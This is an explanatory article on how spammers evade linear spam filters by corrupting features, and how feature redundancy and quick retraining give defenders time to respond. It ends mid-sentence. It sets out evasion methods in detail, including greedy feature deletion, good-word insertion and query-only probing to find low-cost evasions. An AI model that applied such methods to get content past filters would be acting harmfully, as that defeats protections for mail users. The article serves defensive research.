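# Spam filters against adversaries who corrupt features one at a time, and how redundancy buys time to respond

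## How a spam filter weighs features, and what it means to corrupt one

A spam filter separates unwanted bulk mail from the mail a person wants to read. Most filters collect many small pieces of evidence from a message, such as its words and its sender's address, and combine them into a single score. Spammers respond by removing or disguising the evidence, often one piece at a time. For example, they misspell one word, then another, then move to a new web address. This makes the filter worse gradually. The more redundant evidence it has, the longer it stays useful, and its operator can use that time to collect the altered spam and train a replacement.

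Early research mostly left this pressure out and treated spam filtering as a static sorting problem, with a fixed set of messages and a right answer for each. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objected that a working filter faces a stream of mail whose topics and proportions keep changing, errors that differ greatly in the harm they do, and opponents who adapt. Spammers, Fawcett wrote, have "a strong interest in making the 'spam' and 'legitimate' classes indistinguishable", so they change their spam as filters improve.

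### The score and the margin

A feature is a measurable property of a message that a filter uses as evidence. The simplest features are binary. The feature for "money", for example, is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. If every word in a large collection of mail has its own place in a list, each message becomes a long row of zeros with a few ones. This representation discards word order, but it can include more than words. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a survey of the field, describes separate features for a word in the subject line and the same word in the body, and features that record the results of other tests.

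A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Features typical of spam have positive weights and features typical of legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter blocks the message if the score s(x) reaches a threshold t.

The open-source filter SpamAssassin worked this way at the time of Cormack's survey, with about 800 scored rules and a usual threshold of 5 points. Cormack reproduces its tally for one message, which came to 10.2 points. The message's link appeared on two blocklists of web addresses, which added 4.1 and 3.0 points. The link's .biz ending added 2.0, the missing name of the sender 1.0, and the missing recipient line 0.1. A statistical test of the wording came out near even and added nothing.

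A message's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold. For spam it is s(x) − t, which is 5.2 in Cormack's example. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, interpret this distance as the classifier's degree of confidence. It is also the amount by which a spammer must lower the score. The margin in Cormack's example was comfortable, but 9.1 of the message's points came from a single link, including 7.1 from the blocklists. If the link had used a new .biz address that neither blocklist yet contained, the message would have scored 3.1 and reached the inbox.

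(In work on support vector machines, a popular kind of linear classifier, "margin" usually means the distance from the boundary to the nearest training message. The message-by-message sense is the useful one for evasion.)

### Naive Bayes is a linear score too

SpamAssassin's rules came from people. The early statistical filters took their evidence from counts, mostly by a method called naive Bayes, which Sahami and colleagues first applied to spam in 1998. It looks at first like something other than a weighted sum, because it multiplies probabilities. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, show why the difference is superficial. Naive Bayes rests on the assumption that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each feature occurs independently of the others. The odds that a message is spam are then a product with one factor per feature, and taking the logarithm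 turns the product into a sum:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

For binary features the weights follow in one more step. Let pᵢ be the share of spam messages that have feature i, and qᵢ the share of legitimate messages that have it. A message with the feature gets log(pᵢ/qᵢ) from that term, and a message without it gets log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)). The weight is the difference between the two:

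wᵢ = log [ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ]

What remains is the same for every message, so it can move into the threshold.

In Cormack's example, "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its presence gives odds of 20 to 1 for spam, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 3.0. Its absence gives odds of 900 to 995, with a logarithm of about −0.1. The word's weight is the difference, 3.1. Nearly all of that comes from presence, which is why many filters ignore the words a message lacks. A word equally common in both kinds of mail gets a weight of zero.

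The independence assumption is usually false. A message containing "sildenafil" is much more likely than others to contain "Viagra", the brand name of the same drug, yet naive Bayes adds the full log-odds of both. Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call maximum entropy, has the same linear form but fits all the weights together, so it can split the weight between overlapping words or put most of it on one. The two methods can therefore produce very different weights from the same mail.

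### Training, and the cost of blocking good mail

Both methods need examples labeled with the right answer. Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had marked as spam or legitimate, all from before May 1, 2004. They kept every word or header property that occurred at least ten times, which left just under 290,000 features, and tested the filters on 10,000 messages from the following week. Such labels contain mistakes; Cormack cites a 3% error rate for Hotmail users who sorted their own mail.

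A deeper difficulty is that a spam filter learns from old mail but classifies new mail, and spammers want the two to differ. Standard learning algorithms depend on the training data and the data classified later coming from the same distribution, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) call stationarity in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*.

Once the weights are set, someone has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of spam it lets through. A missed spam message is a small annoyance, but a blocked legitimate message may vanish without its sender or recipient knowing. Cormack once wrote a rule to stop a flood of bounced messages from a spam campaign that had forged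 Cormack's address. The rule worked very well, but it also blocked a foreign embassy's reply about a visa application because the reply quoted the address in the same form as the bounces.

The programmer Paul Graham, whom Fawcett quotes, regarded false positives as bugs and catching more spam as mere optimization. Evaluators have differed on what false positive rate to use. The 2003 Data Mining Cup competition allowed at most 1%, while Lowd and Meek fixed theirs at 10%, a rate they attributed partly to users' labelling errors.

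Because of this asymmetry, the operator can't counter evasion simply by lowering the threshold. If spammers lower their messages' scores by two points, lowering the threshold by two points would catch them again, but it would also catch some legitimate messages with scores in that gap. The margin therefore has to come from the evidence in the spam.

### Deletion, insertion and change of value

Corrupting a feature means changing a message so that the feature no longer gives true evidence. The simplest way is to delete the feature. When filters had learned that "Viagra" occurs mostly in spam, spammers wrote "vi@gra", which people can still read easily. The filter has no weight for the new string, the feature for the old word becomes 0, and the score falls by that feature's weight. Fawcett collected other examples from 2003, including invisible HTML comments in the middle of words. *Nightmare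 at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) models this formally with an adversary who, after training, zeroes up to K features of each message, choosing the ones whose loss does the most harm.

A deletion can leave traces. Some filters of Fawcett's time removed stray punctuation and false HTML tags before they scanned the text, and counted their presence as further evidence of spam. In that case the spammer removes one spam feature but adds another, and only the net change in the score matters.

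In an insertion attack, the spammer leaves the sales pitch alone and adds words typical of legitimate mail, whose negative weights lower the score. Lowd and Meek measured how much one word could lower it, on a scale where the median blocked spam message lies 1 above the threshold. The most negative weight was −0.13 in their naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in their logistic regression filter, where adding that single word would move the median message most of the way to the threshold. But such a word is hard to find. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already padded their mail that way.

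The most general kind of corruption is an arbitrary change of value. For a binary feature this adds nothing new, since the only possible changes are from 1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. It matters for features with other values, such as the share of capital letters. Suppose a filter measures that share relative to the average message and gives it a weight of 2. A spam message with a value of 1.5 then gets 3 points from this feature. Deletion sets the value to 0 and removes those 3 points, but a spammer who uses unusually few capitals can lower the value to −1.5 and reduce the score by 6.

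All these models need some limit on the adversary. Dekel and colleagues point out that a classifier has no chance against someone who can remove everything, so they give each feature an importance value and cap the total value the adversary may corrupt in one message. Real spam is also roughly limited, because it must still deliver what Cormack calls its payload, which is the product name, link or telephone number the recipient is supposed to act on.

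### Evasion, poisoning and drift

All of these changes are forms of evasion, in which the spammer alters a message and the trained filter stays the same. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data by getting chosen messages into the mail from which the filter learns, so it learns the wrong weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, classifies poisoning as an attack during training and evasion as an attack after deployment.

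Older writing on spam uses the term "poisoning" more loosely. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) applies it to inserting good words into spam, and also to an experiment in which a poisoned filter blocked more legitimate mail. The confusion is partly understandable, because when users report a padded spam message, its innocent words enter the next training set labeled "spam", so an attempt at evasion can unintentionally poison the filter.

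The data also change for reasons unrelated to filters. This ordinary drift would make a filter less accurate even if no spammer tried to evade it. Fawcett found that "nigeria", "lagos" and "assistance" suddenly became common in one archive in the eighteenth week of 2002, with a wave of advance-fee fraud. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with the faces of wanted Iraqi officials, and within months most of the words peculiar to it had lost their value as evidence. The proportion of spam also varies, and in one user's mail it ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

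Adversarial drift is change over time that adversaries cause by reacting to the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, take the term from Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, and distinguish it from ordinary drift in three ways. Only the malicious messages change. The change depends on the filter in use, because the adversary learns about that filter first. The change is meant to defeat the filter, so one that does not reduce the filter's performance does not count. Because the change depends on the filter, whoever designs the filter has some influence over how the spam will change.

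Both kinds of drift lower a filter's accuracy, so a decline alone does not show which kind caused it. For example, *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, found that models caught a smaller share of spam from later periods, but this result does not identify the cause. Research on malicious software faces the same problem. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) treats drift as separate from evasion and poisoning, then examines how those two attacks affect the tools meant to detect drift.

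### Filters A and B

Two invented filters allow an exact comparison of designs. Both use the same ten binary features, all signs of spam, and block any message that scores 4 or more. An unaltered spam message has all ten features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features 4 and 5 | Features 6 to 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 each | 0.2 each | 10 |
| Filter B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each | 1 each | 10 |

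Untouched spam therefore scores 10 in both filters and has a margin of 6. No weight is negative, so a spammer can lower the score only by deleting features. Filter B can lose more features than filter A before spam gets through, because each deletion lowers its score by at most 1 point.

Ordinary training can produce something like filter A. Dekel and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one feature always equals the correct label and common training methods are likely to put most of the weight on it. Milder versions occur in practice. On Lowd and Meek's scale, where the median blocked spam message has a margin of 1, the largest positive weight was 0.54 in the logistic regression filter and 0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. The corresponding shares of the margin are 0.83 for filter A and 0.17 for filter B.

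We assume that the two filters are equally accurate on untouched mail. This is a simplification, because in Lowd and Meek's test the filter with the more extreme weights missed 31% fewer spam messages at the same false positive rate. Equal accuracy also requires feature 1 to be almost absent from legitimate mail, because filter A blocks any message that has it, even if nothing else in the message is suspicious. Filter B blocks a message only when at least four features occur together. Under this assumption, an operator who compared the filters on last month's mail would have no reason to prefer either.

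## How an adversary chooses which feature to corrupt next

A spammer must bring a message's score below the threshold to get it past a linear filter. Each possible change removes some points but has a drawback, such as taking an hour's work or making the advertisement less persuasive. A spammer who knows the weights can rank the changes by points removed relative to the size of the drawback and start at the top of the list.

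The ranking depends on how much each feature contributes to the particular message's score, wᵢxᵢ, so a word with a large positive weight doesn't matter to a spammer whose message doesn't contain it. Insertions belong in the same ranking as deletions, because adding a word with a weight of −0.6 lowers the score as much as deleting one with a weight of 0.6.

### Two deletions or seven

Suppose every deletion takes the same effort. Against filter A, the spammer first deletes feature 1, which contributes 5 of the message's 10 points. The score falls to 5, still above the threshold of 4. Feature 2 contributes the most of what is left, and deleting it lowers the score to 3, so the message gets through. In filter B, every feature contributes 1 point, so the order makes no difference. After six deletions the score is 4, which the filter still blocks. The seventh lowers it to 3, and the message gets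 through.

The hardness of evasion is the number, or total cost, of feature changes an adversary needs to get a message past the filter. Here it is 2 for filter A and 7 for filter B, although both filters give unaltered spam a margin of 6.

When all features are equally hard to corrupt, no plan needs fewer deletions than this greedy one. The k largest contributions add up to at least as much as any other k, so if deleting them is not enough, deleting any other k is not enough either. Globerson and Roweis model an adversary who can delete K features and likewise removes those with the K largest contributions.

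The greedy rule can miss the cheapest combination when features have different costs. Suppose feature 1 of filter A is a web address that costs 6 units to replace, while every other feature costs 1 unit to delete. Feature 2 then offers 2 points per unit, feature 3 offers 1, and feature 1 only about 0.83. A spammer who follows the rule corrupts features 2, 3 and 1 in that order, at a total cost of 8. Corrupting only features 1 and 2 would have lowered the score to 3 at a cost of 7. Finding the cheapest combination is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard problem about choosing items by value and weight, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

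### A game between the filter and the spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated the spammer's choice of which features to change as one move in a game. The filter's operator gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and loses much more by blocking legitimate mail than by letting spam through. The spammer gains when spam gets through and loses a little with every change. In their experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for a delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so it was worth adding up to about 20 words. If every disguise that would fool the filter lost more units than delivery gained, the spammer sent the message unaltered.

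Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is impractical because there are so many possible filters. Ten binary features allow 1,024 messages, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort those messages into spam and legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues therefore computed only the spammer's best attack on an ordinary naive Bayes filter and the operator's best reply to that attack.

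For the first move, they wrote the spammer's problem as

minimize Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)  subject to  Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(x′ᵢ)] ≥ gap(x)

Here Wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ, LO is the log-odds that a feature value adds to the naive Bayes score, and gap(x) is the message's margin. They call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. To find it, they rounded the log-odds to whole steps and built a table of the lowest-cost way to reduce the score by each number of steps, using only the first feature, then the first two, and so on, with each entry computed from earlier ones. When all added words cost the same, the greedy rule was enough and took less than 5 milliseconds per message. When the cost depended on a word's length, the calculation took around half a second, so computation is hardly an obstacle for a spammer who knows the weights.

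The second move requires the operator to ask where disguised spam ends up. If A(x) is the message into which the spammer turns x, the probability of seeing a message x′ among the spam becomes

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

With filter A, ordinary spam that loses features 1 and 2 arrives with a score of 3 and the other eight features intact. The original filter would deliver this message, but an operator who expects the disguise recognizes the combination and blocks it. Under the formula, a message that still has all ten features now looks legitimate, because a spammer who could disguise it would have done so. The reply therefore works well against the spammer in the model but could fail against one who doesn't bother with the disguise.

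In the model, each player knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer also knows the naive Bayes classifier, including every probability in it. The spammer believes that the operator is unaware of the attack. The operator has clean training data from before the attack and assumes that the spammer disguises each message at the lowest possible cost. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that such complete information is unlikely in practice, but they think each side could make a rough guess.

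The test of the two moves used Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add words, with either a fixed penalty per word or a penalty per character, or replace words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. The table gives the number of spam messages missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad for the operator as missing a spam message.

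| Spammer's options | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Add words, fixed price | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, price per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding at most 20 words to each spam message was enough to get all of them past naive Bayes. The adversary-aware filter brought the amount of missed spam back to its original level without blocking any legitimate mail, but it recovered less when the spammer used synonyms. These results are for an operator who has guessed the spammer's method exactly, so they show the most that this kind of anticipation could achieve.

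The spammer in this test also never got to respond to the new filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe the work as the first two steps of a longer exchange in which each side keeps responding to the other. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a longer exchange in which the spammer added words. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes imitation of the current filter and attacked the imitation. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the exchange never stabilized, and the operator's results alternated between two levels. This happened because the best "good" words became common in spam once spammers used them, and so stopped being good. The spammers then dropped those words, which again occurred mostly in legitimate mail and by the next round were worth adding again. A feature that spammers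 have corrupted can therefore recover its value as evidence if they leave it alone for long enough.

### Finding the weak points by experiment

Few spammers know a large mail provider's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion to their paper on good words, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could learn by testing. Their spammer can send any message to an account behind the filter and see whether it arrives. The spammer knows which features the filter uses and starts with one spam message that it blocks and one legitimate message that it delivers. The spammer tries to find a message that gets through at close to the lowest possible cost, which does not require working out the whole filter. The number of test messages, or queries, may grow only polynomially with the number of features.

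If the features can take any numerical value and the effort of changing one is proportional to the size of the change, the best attack alters only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to effort, because the same effort on any other feature would lower the spam score less. The spammer can estimate all the weights by starting from a message close to the threshold and changing one feature at a time until the filter's decision flips.

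Binary features are harder, because the spammer can switch each one only once and may need to change several. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But they also show that, if every change costs the same, a spammer can get within twice the minimum cost without learning the weights. The procedure begins with the legitimate message and treats every difference from the ideal spam message as a change. It then repeats two steps for as long as either one shortens the list of changes:

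1. Undo any single change if the message still gets through without it.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change if the message still gets through.

Suppose, for example, that a spammer is attacking Filter A and the legitimate message has none of the ten features, so the spammer starts with ten deletions. Restoring feature 1 gives a score of 5, and the filter blocks the message, so feature 1 stays deleted. The spammer can restore features 2, 3 and 4, which bring the score to 3.5, but not feature 5, which would bring it to exactly 4. Features 6 and 7 can also be restored, for a score of 3.9, but 8, 9 and 10 cannot. Five deletions remain. The spammer then tries swaps and finds that deleting feature 2 allows both 8 and 9 to be restored, followed by 5 and 10. Only features 1 and 2 are still missing. These are the fewest deletions that evade the filter, and the spammer found them using only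 whether each test message arrived.

The proof of the factor of two is short. Suppose the best evasion uses m changes and removes the D points it needs to remove, while the procedure has stopped with more than 2m changes. None of those changes is superfluous, so any 2m of them together remove less than D. Group these into m pairs, and the weakest pair removes less than D/m. The best evasion has only m changes, so at least one of them removes D/m or more. That change could replace the weakest pair, which means that the procedure should not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two evasions share.)

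Lowd and Meek tested the method on the two Hotmail filters from their good-word study. They let the spammer change only words that are easy to guess, and they measured the spammer's effort by the number of words added or disguised. They ran the procedure 1,000 times for each filter and word list and compared its result with the true minimum, which they calculated greedily from the filter's weights.

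| Filter and word list | Median changes | Largest number of changes | Median ratio to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Logistic regression, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Logistic regression, 1,000 common words | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

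No run ended with more than 1.5 times the minimum cost. These figures leave out the runs (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for logistic regression) that failed at the start because the spammer never found two messages that differed in one word and fell on opposite sides of the threshold. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair.

Logistic regression had larger weights and, as the comparison of filters A and B would suggest, was easier to evade. The median spammer needed fewer than half as many changes to get past it. It was also more accurate on untouched mail, so an operator who chose by that accuracy alone would have picked it.

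Whether so many queries are worthwhile depends on how much mail the spammer wants to send. In their good-word study, Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A spammer can also skip the queries and add more words to each message. By choosing words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes with 112 added words and past logistic regression with 149. With about 62,000 queries, naive Bayes required only 29 added words, and with about 69,000, logistic regression required only 9. Random errors in the filter's answers would not help the operator much, since a spammer could repeat each test and average the results, and the errors would also harm ordinary users.

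### One change at a time, or all at once

A spammer can use a ranking of features to choose which one to corrupt first, but not to decide how many to corrupt before sending the next batch of mail. If the spammer deleted all ten features of the example at once, filters A and B would fail on the same day, and filter B's redundancy would give its operator no extra time to respond. Whether redundancy provides that time depends on spammers having reasons not to corrupt them all at once.

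The most obvious reason to limit changes is that they can weaken the sales message. Lowd and Meek measure the harm to the spammer as distance from the message that makes the best pitch, and they expect removing the product's name to do more harm than removing most other words. Against filter A, a spammer who deleted everything would make eight unnecessary changes, some of which might put off buyers.

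Spammers also have good reason to stop altering a message as soon as it gets through, and there is evidence that some do. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues) describes the contents of 16 servers, obtained in August 2010, that were behind Cutwail, a large botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Each of Cutwail's control servers ran the SpamAssassin filter. When a customer wrote a new message template, the software automatically tested it against the filter, and the customer could adjust it until it passed. Since SpamAssassin's rules and scores are public, these spammers were close to the fully informed adversary for that one filter.

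Spammers knew much less about the private filters of large mail providers. Receiving servers accepted about 30% of Cutwail's messages, but an accepted message did not necessarily reach the inbox. More than half of the reported errors came from invalid addresses, and only 3.5% of mail servers reported flagging the content as spam. To learn more, a spammer has to set up test accounts and wait for the results. *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, by Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, describes such accounts, which they found when they infiltrated another botnet, Storm, in the winter of 2007–08. They also collected about 22,000 distinct templates, far more than the number of campaigns, and took this as a sign of constant tuning against filters. Neither study reports how many features changed from one version of a template to the next, so the evidence that spammers repeatedly adjusted their templates is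 stronger than the evidence that they changed one feature at a time.

A spammer who stops early also reveals less to the filter's operator. When Lowd and Meek simulated attacks to retrain their filters, they added words one at a time and stopped once the message passed, partly because this gave the filter less useful information. A spammer who used every trick at once would put examples of all of them into the operator's next training set.

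Some circumstances favor larger jumps. Without any feedback, a spammer has to overshoot to be reasonably sure of success, which is why the attacks without queries needed so many more words. Speed can also matter, because about 46% of Cutwail's bots appeared on a blocklist within three hours of coming online. A spammer who spent that time on a template that filters still blocked would waste much of the botnet's value. Li and Vorobeychik describe evasion in general as rather quick, and retraining as the slow and costly part because someone has to label many new messages.

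Redundancy can affect which feature a spammer corrupts next. Against filter B, a spammer who tests one ordinary message and sees only whether it arrives will notice no change from the first six deletions. A patient spammer can get around this by first constructing a message right at the threshold, where each deletion has a visible effect, as in Lowd and Meek's procedure. A less patient one may give up on that feature or start changing several at once. In real campaigns, some messages start closer to the threshold than others, so the spammer would see partial progress as a gradual rise in the share delivered.

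### Losing a feature everywhere, or in one message at a time

A single message can't show whether a missing feature has disappeared from the whole campaign or only from that message. When a whole campaign moves to a new web address, the old address disappears from all of its messages, and the filter loses that feature unless the spammers return to it. But a spammer can also remove a different word from each message, in which case each word remains useful for detecting part of the spam. Storm's templates made some variation of this kind easy, because they filled in names, subject lines and random strings separately for each message.

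An adversary who can choose separately for each message is at least as strong as one who must make the same choice for all of them. Suppose half of the spam reaching filter B has only features 1 to 5, and the other half has only features 6 to 10, so every message scores 5. If the adversary can delete any two features from each message, every score falls to 3 and all the spam gets through. An adversary who must delete the same two features everywhere does best by choosing two from the same group, such as 1 and 2, which still leaves half of the spam blocked. Getting everything through would take four deletions, two from each group.

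The same relation holds for any filter. Write Lⱼ(S) for the loss on message j, meaning the penalty for the filter's error, after the adversary deletes the set of features S. If S may contain at most K features, then

max over S of Σ Lⱼ(S)  ≤  Σ max over Sⱼ of Lⱼ(Sⱼ)

On the left the adversary chooses one set for all messages, and on the right a separate set Sⱼ for each. Globerson and Roweis considered both versions and called the single choice "less pessimistic". They designed their main method against the stronger adversary, who chooses a set for each message, partly because the calculation is easier. It only requires finding the K largest contributions in each message. The obvious method for a single choice is to try every possible set, and with 1,000 features and K = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³. In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (2019),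 Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues also let their adversary pick different features in every message.

A guarantee against the stronger adversary therefore also covers gradual loss. If a filter still works when an adversary deletes the six features whose loss does the most harm from each message, it will also work after any six features have disappeared from all spam, in any order. The guarantee is also cautious because it assumes the adversary knows the filter. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors note that real spammers may not know the filter's details and would then be weaker than the adversary in their model.

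An operator who prepares for attacks that never come may give up accuracy on ordinary mail. Li and Vorobeychik criticize models whose adversary only maximizes the operator's loss as overly conservative, because a real spammer wants to get mail through with little effort, not to do the filter as much harm as possible. The guarantee is also limited to a fixed number of features. Filter B withstands the loss of six from a typical spam message but not a seventh, and how many weeks those losses take depends on how quickly spammers make their changes.

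## The cycle of attack, detection, retraining and change

A filter's redundancy determines how many changes a spammer has to make, but an operator also needs to know how long those changes will take and whether a new filter will be ready by then. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes this timing from the defender's side. The system checked 25 billion user actions a day for phishing, fraud and spam, and the paper divides the system's contest with attackers into four phases that can repeat indefinitely.

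### Four phases

In the Attack phase, an attacker has started sending something new and the defender has not noticed. Despite its name, the Detect phase begins after the defender notices the attack. It lasts while the defender trains a model or extends a list of known bad links, and loads the result into the running filters. The Defense phase begins once the response works and continues until the attacker realizes that the messages no longer get through. In the Mutate phase, the attacker finds a way around the response, and the next attack restarts the cycle.

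The attacker controls the first two phases and the defender controls the other two. During the first two, only the attacker's own resources and some site-wide limits on sending restrict the attack.

| Phase | Begins when | In control | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | a new attack starts | Attacker | Shorten it with user reports and automatic searches for unusual activity |
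| Detect | the defender notices | Attacker | Shorten it by building and deploying features and models faster |
| Defense | the response takes effect | Defender | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | the attacker notices the response | Defender | Lengthen it by relying on features that cost more to change |

One way to hide a response from a suspected phisher was to keep their messages visible only in their own account. A phisher who checked that account would find nothing wrong. This works less well against someone who also controls a receiving account, as Lowd and Meek's spammer does.

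An early phishing campaign on Facebook shows the rest of the cycle. The attackers used hijacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends, and Facebook filtered them by their text and volume. The attackers then inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread the messages over more of the site's channels. Facebook then used reports from users, signs that a message had been disguised, and the IP addresses from which the messages came. Changing a subject line takes almost no effort, but to vary their IP addresses the attackers had to use botnets and networks of proxy servers around the world.

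Facebook shortened the Detect phase mainly through engineering. At first, programmers had to write, review and test code for each new feature, then install it on thousands of machines. The engineers then created a small language for defining features, which let them load new ones into the running filters without a restart.

The defender cannot always both shorten the attacker's phases and lengthen its own. Facebook's system updated its fastest features within 10 to 15 milliseconds. These were simple counts, such as how often users had posted a link in the past hour. Features that combined more information about a link or IP address took 5 to 10 seconds. The slowest, such as the number of different users who had posted a link, took up to a day. Stein and colleagues expected the slower, more complex features to be harder for attackers to adapt to, so they used all three kinds.

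The four phases correspond closely to filter lifetime and response time. A filter's lifetime runs from deployment until spam gets through again, which covers Defense and Mutate. If the operator notices nothing before then, the response time covers Attack and Detect. Redundancy mostly lengthens Mutate, because changing seven features usually takes a spammer longer than changing two.

### Why speed came before accuracy

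Stein and colleagues plotted one phishing attack hour by hour. It began with a few accounts and grew exponentially, because every victim who typed a password into the attackers' page gave them another account to send from. Facebook's system detected the attack in hour 8 and responded immediately. Facebook then improved the response and returned the stolen accounts to their owners, and the volume fell as the attackers ran out of accounts.

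When an attack grows like this, delaying a classifier by a day to improve it can do more harm than good. Stein and colleagues prefer a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They also favor a quick response because training data lose relevance as the attack changes, and because engineers who refine the response to one attack are not working on the others.

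The comparison is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it applies less well to email. Facebook messages came from friends, whom users tended to trust, and users often read them at once. A mail filter usually has some time before the recipient reads a message. False positives may also have done less harm on Facebook, where one possible response was to make users prove their identity, than in a mail system that silently discards messages. A mail operator therefore has less reason to accept twice as many false positives to gain a day.

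### Reacting and anticipating

In Facebook's cycle, the defender always acts after the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) calls this a reactive arms race. The adversary studies the classifier and devises an attack. The designer then studies the new attack messages and responds by retraining the classifier on them, adding features that can detect them, or both. In an example from Biggio and colleagues' chapter on support vector machines, the retrained filter treats "che4p" as a sign of spam, and the spammer has to find another way to misspell "cheap".

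Image spam went through several such rounds. In 2006, spammers began putting their text in attached images, which text-only filters could not read. Designers responded with software that recognized letters in images, and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers added random visual noise, which defeated both. Researchers then trained classifiers on visual properties that distinguish spam images from photographs and charts. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues do not claim that the classifiers caused this. Images also took longer to generate and used more bandwidth than text, which limited how many a spammer could send.

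The alternative is a proactive arms race, in which the designer simulates likely attacks before deployment, measures the damage, strengthens the classifier, and repeats the process on the new version. Biggio and colleagues argue that this delays each step of the reactive race, because the real adversary then needs more time, skill and resources to find a weakness. The system should stay secure for longer and need human attention less often. They present this as a design principle and give no measurements of how long such systems stay secure.

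Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tried the idea on real mail. They trained two filters on the oldest 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages in their collection and tested them on mail from the following four years. One was a well-tuned naive Bayes filter. For the other, they assumed that spammers would shift the features of their messages to cause as many errors as possible, subject to a penalty that rose steeply with the size of the shift, and they chose the filter's weights to suit the shifted messages. They report that this second filter was more effective and needed significantly less retraining. This fits the claim that a filter stays effective longer if it is designed to anticipate spammers' changes, though they tested only one model of how spammers behave.

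Anticipating attacks can also fail because, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledge, it does not cover aspects of the adversary that are unknown or that change later. A designer who had prepared for misspelled words in 2005 would still not have been ready for image spam in 2006.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that defenders should consider proactive and reactive security together. Proactive security tries to increase the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade a model, while reactive security tries to reduce the delay before the defender detects and repairs the damage. They warn that some designs that make a model harder to degrade also make it harder to repair.

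### When reacting is good enough

A defender who knows little about the attacker may gain nothing from planning ahead. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues prove in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) that under certain conditions a defender who only reacts can do almost as well as one who prepared with full knowledge of the system.

Their model represents an organization's computers as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and going from there into a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and the more the defender spends on a step, the more it costs the attacker to use it. In each round, the defender divides the budget, an attacker who knows the division chooses a route, and the defender then sees the route. The reactive strategy starts with no knowledge of the system. After each attack, it moves some of the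 budget from the other steps to the ones the attacker used.

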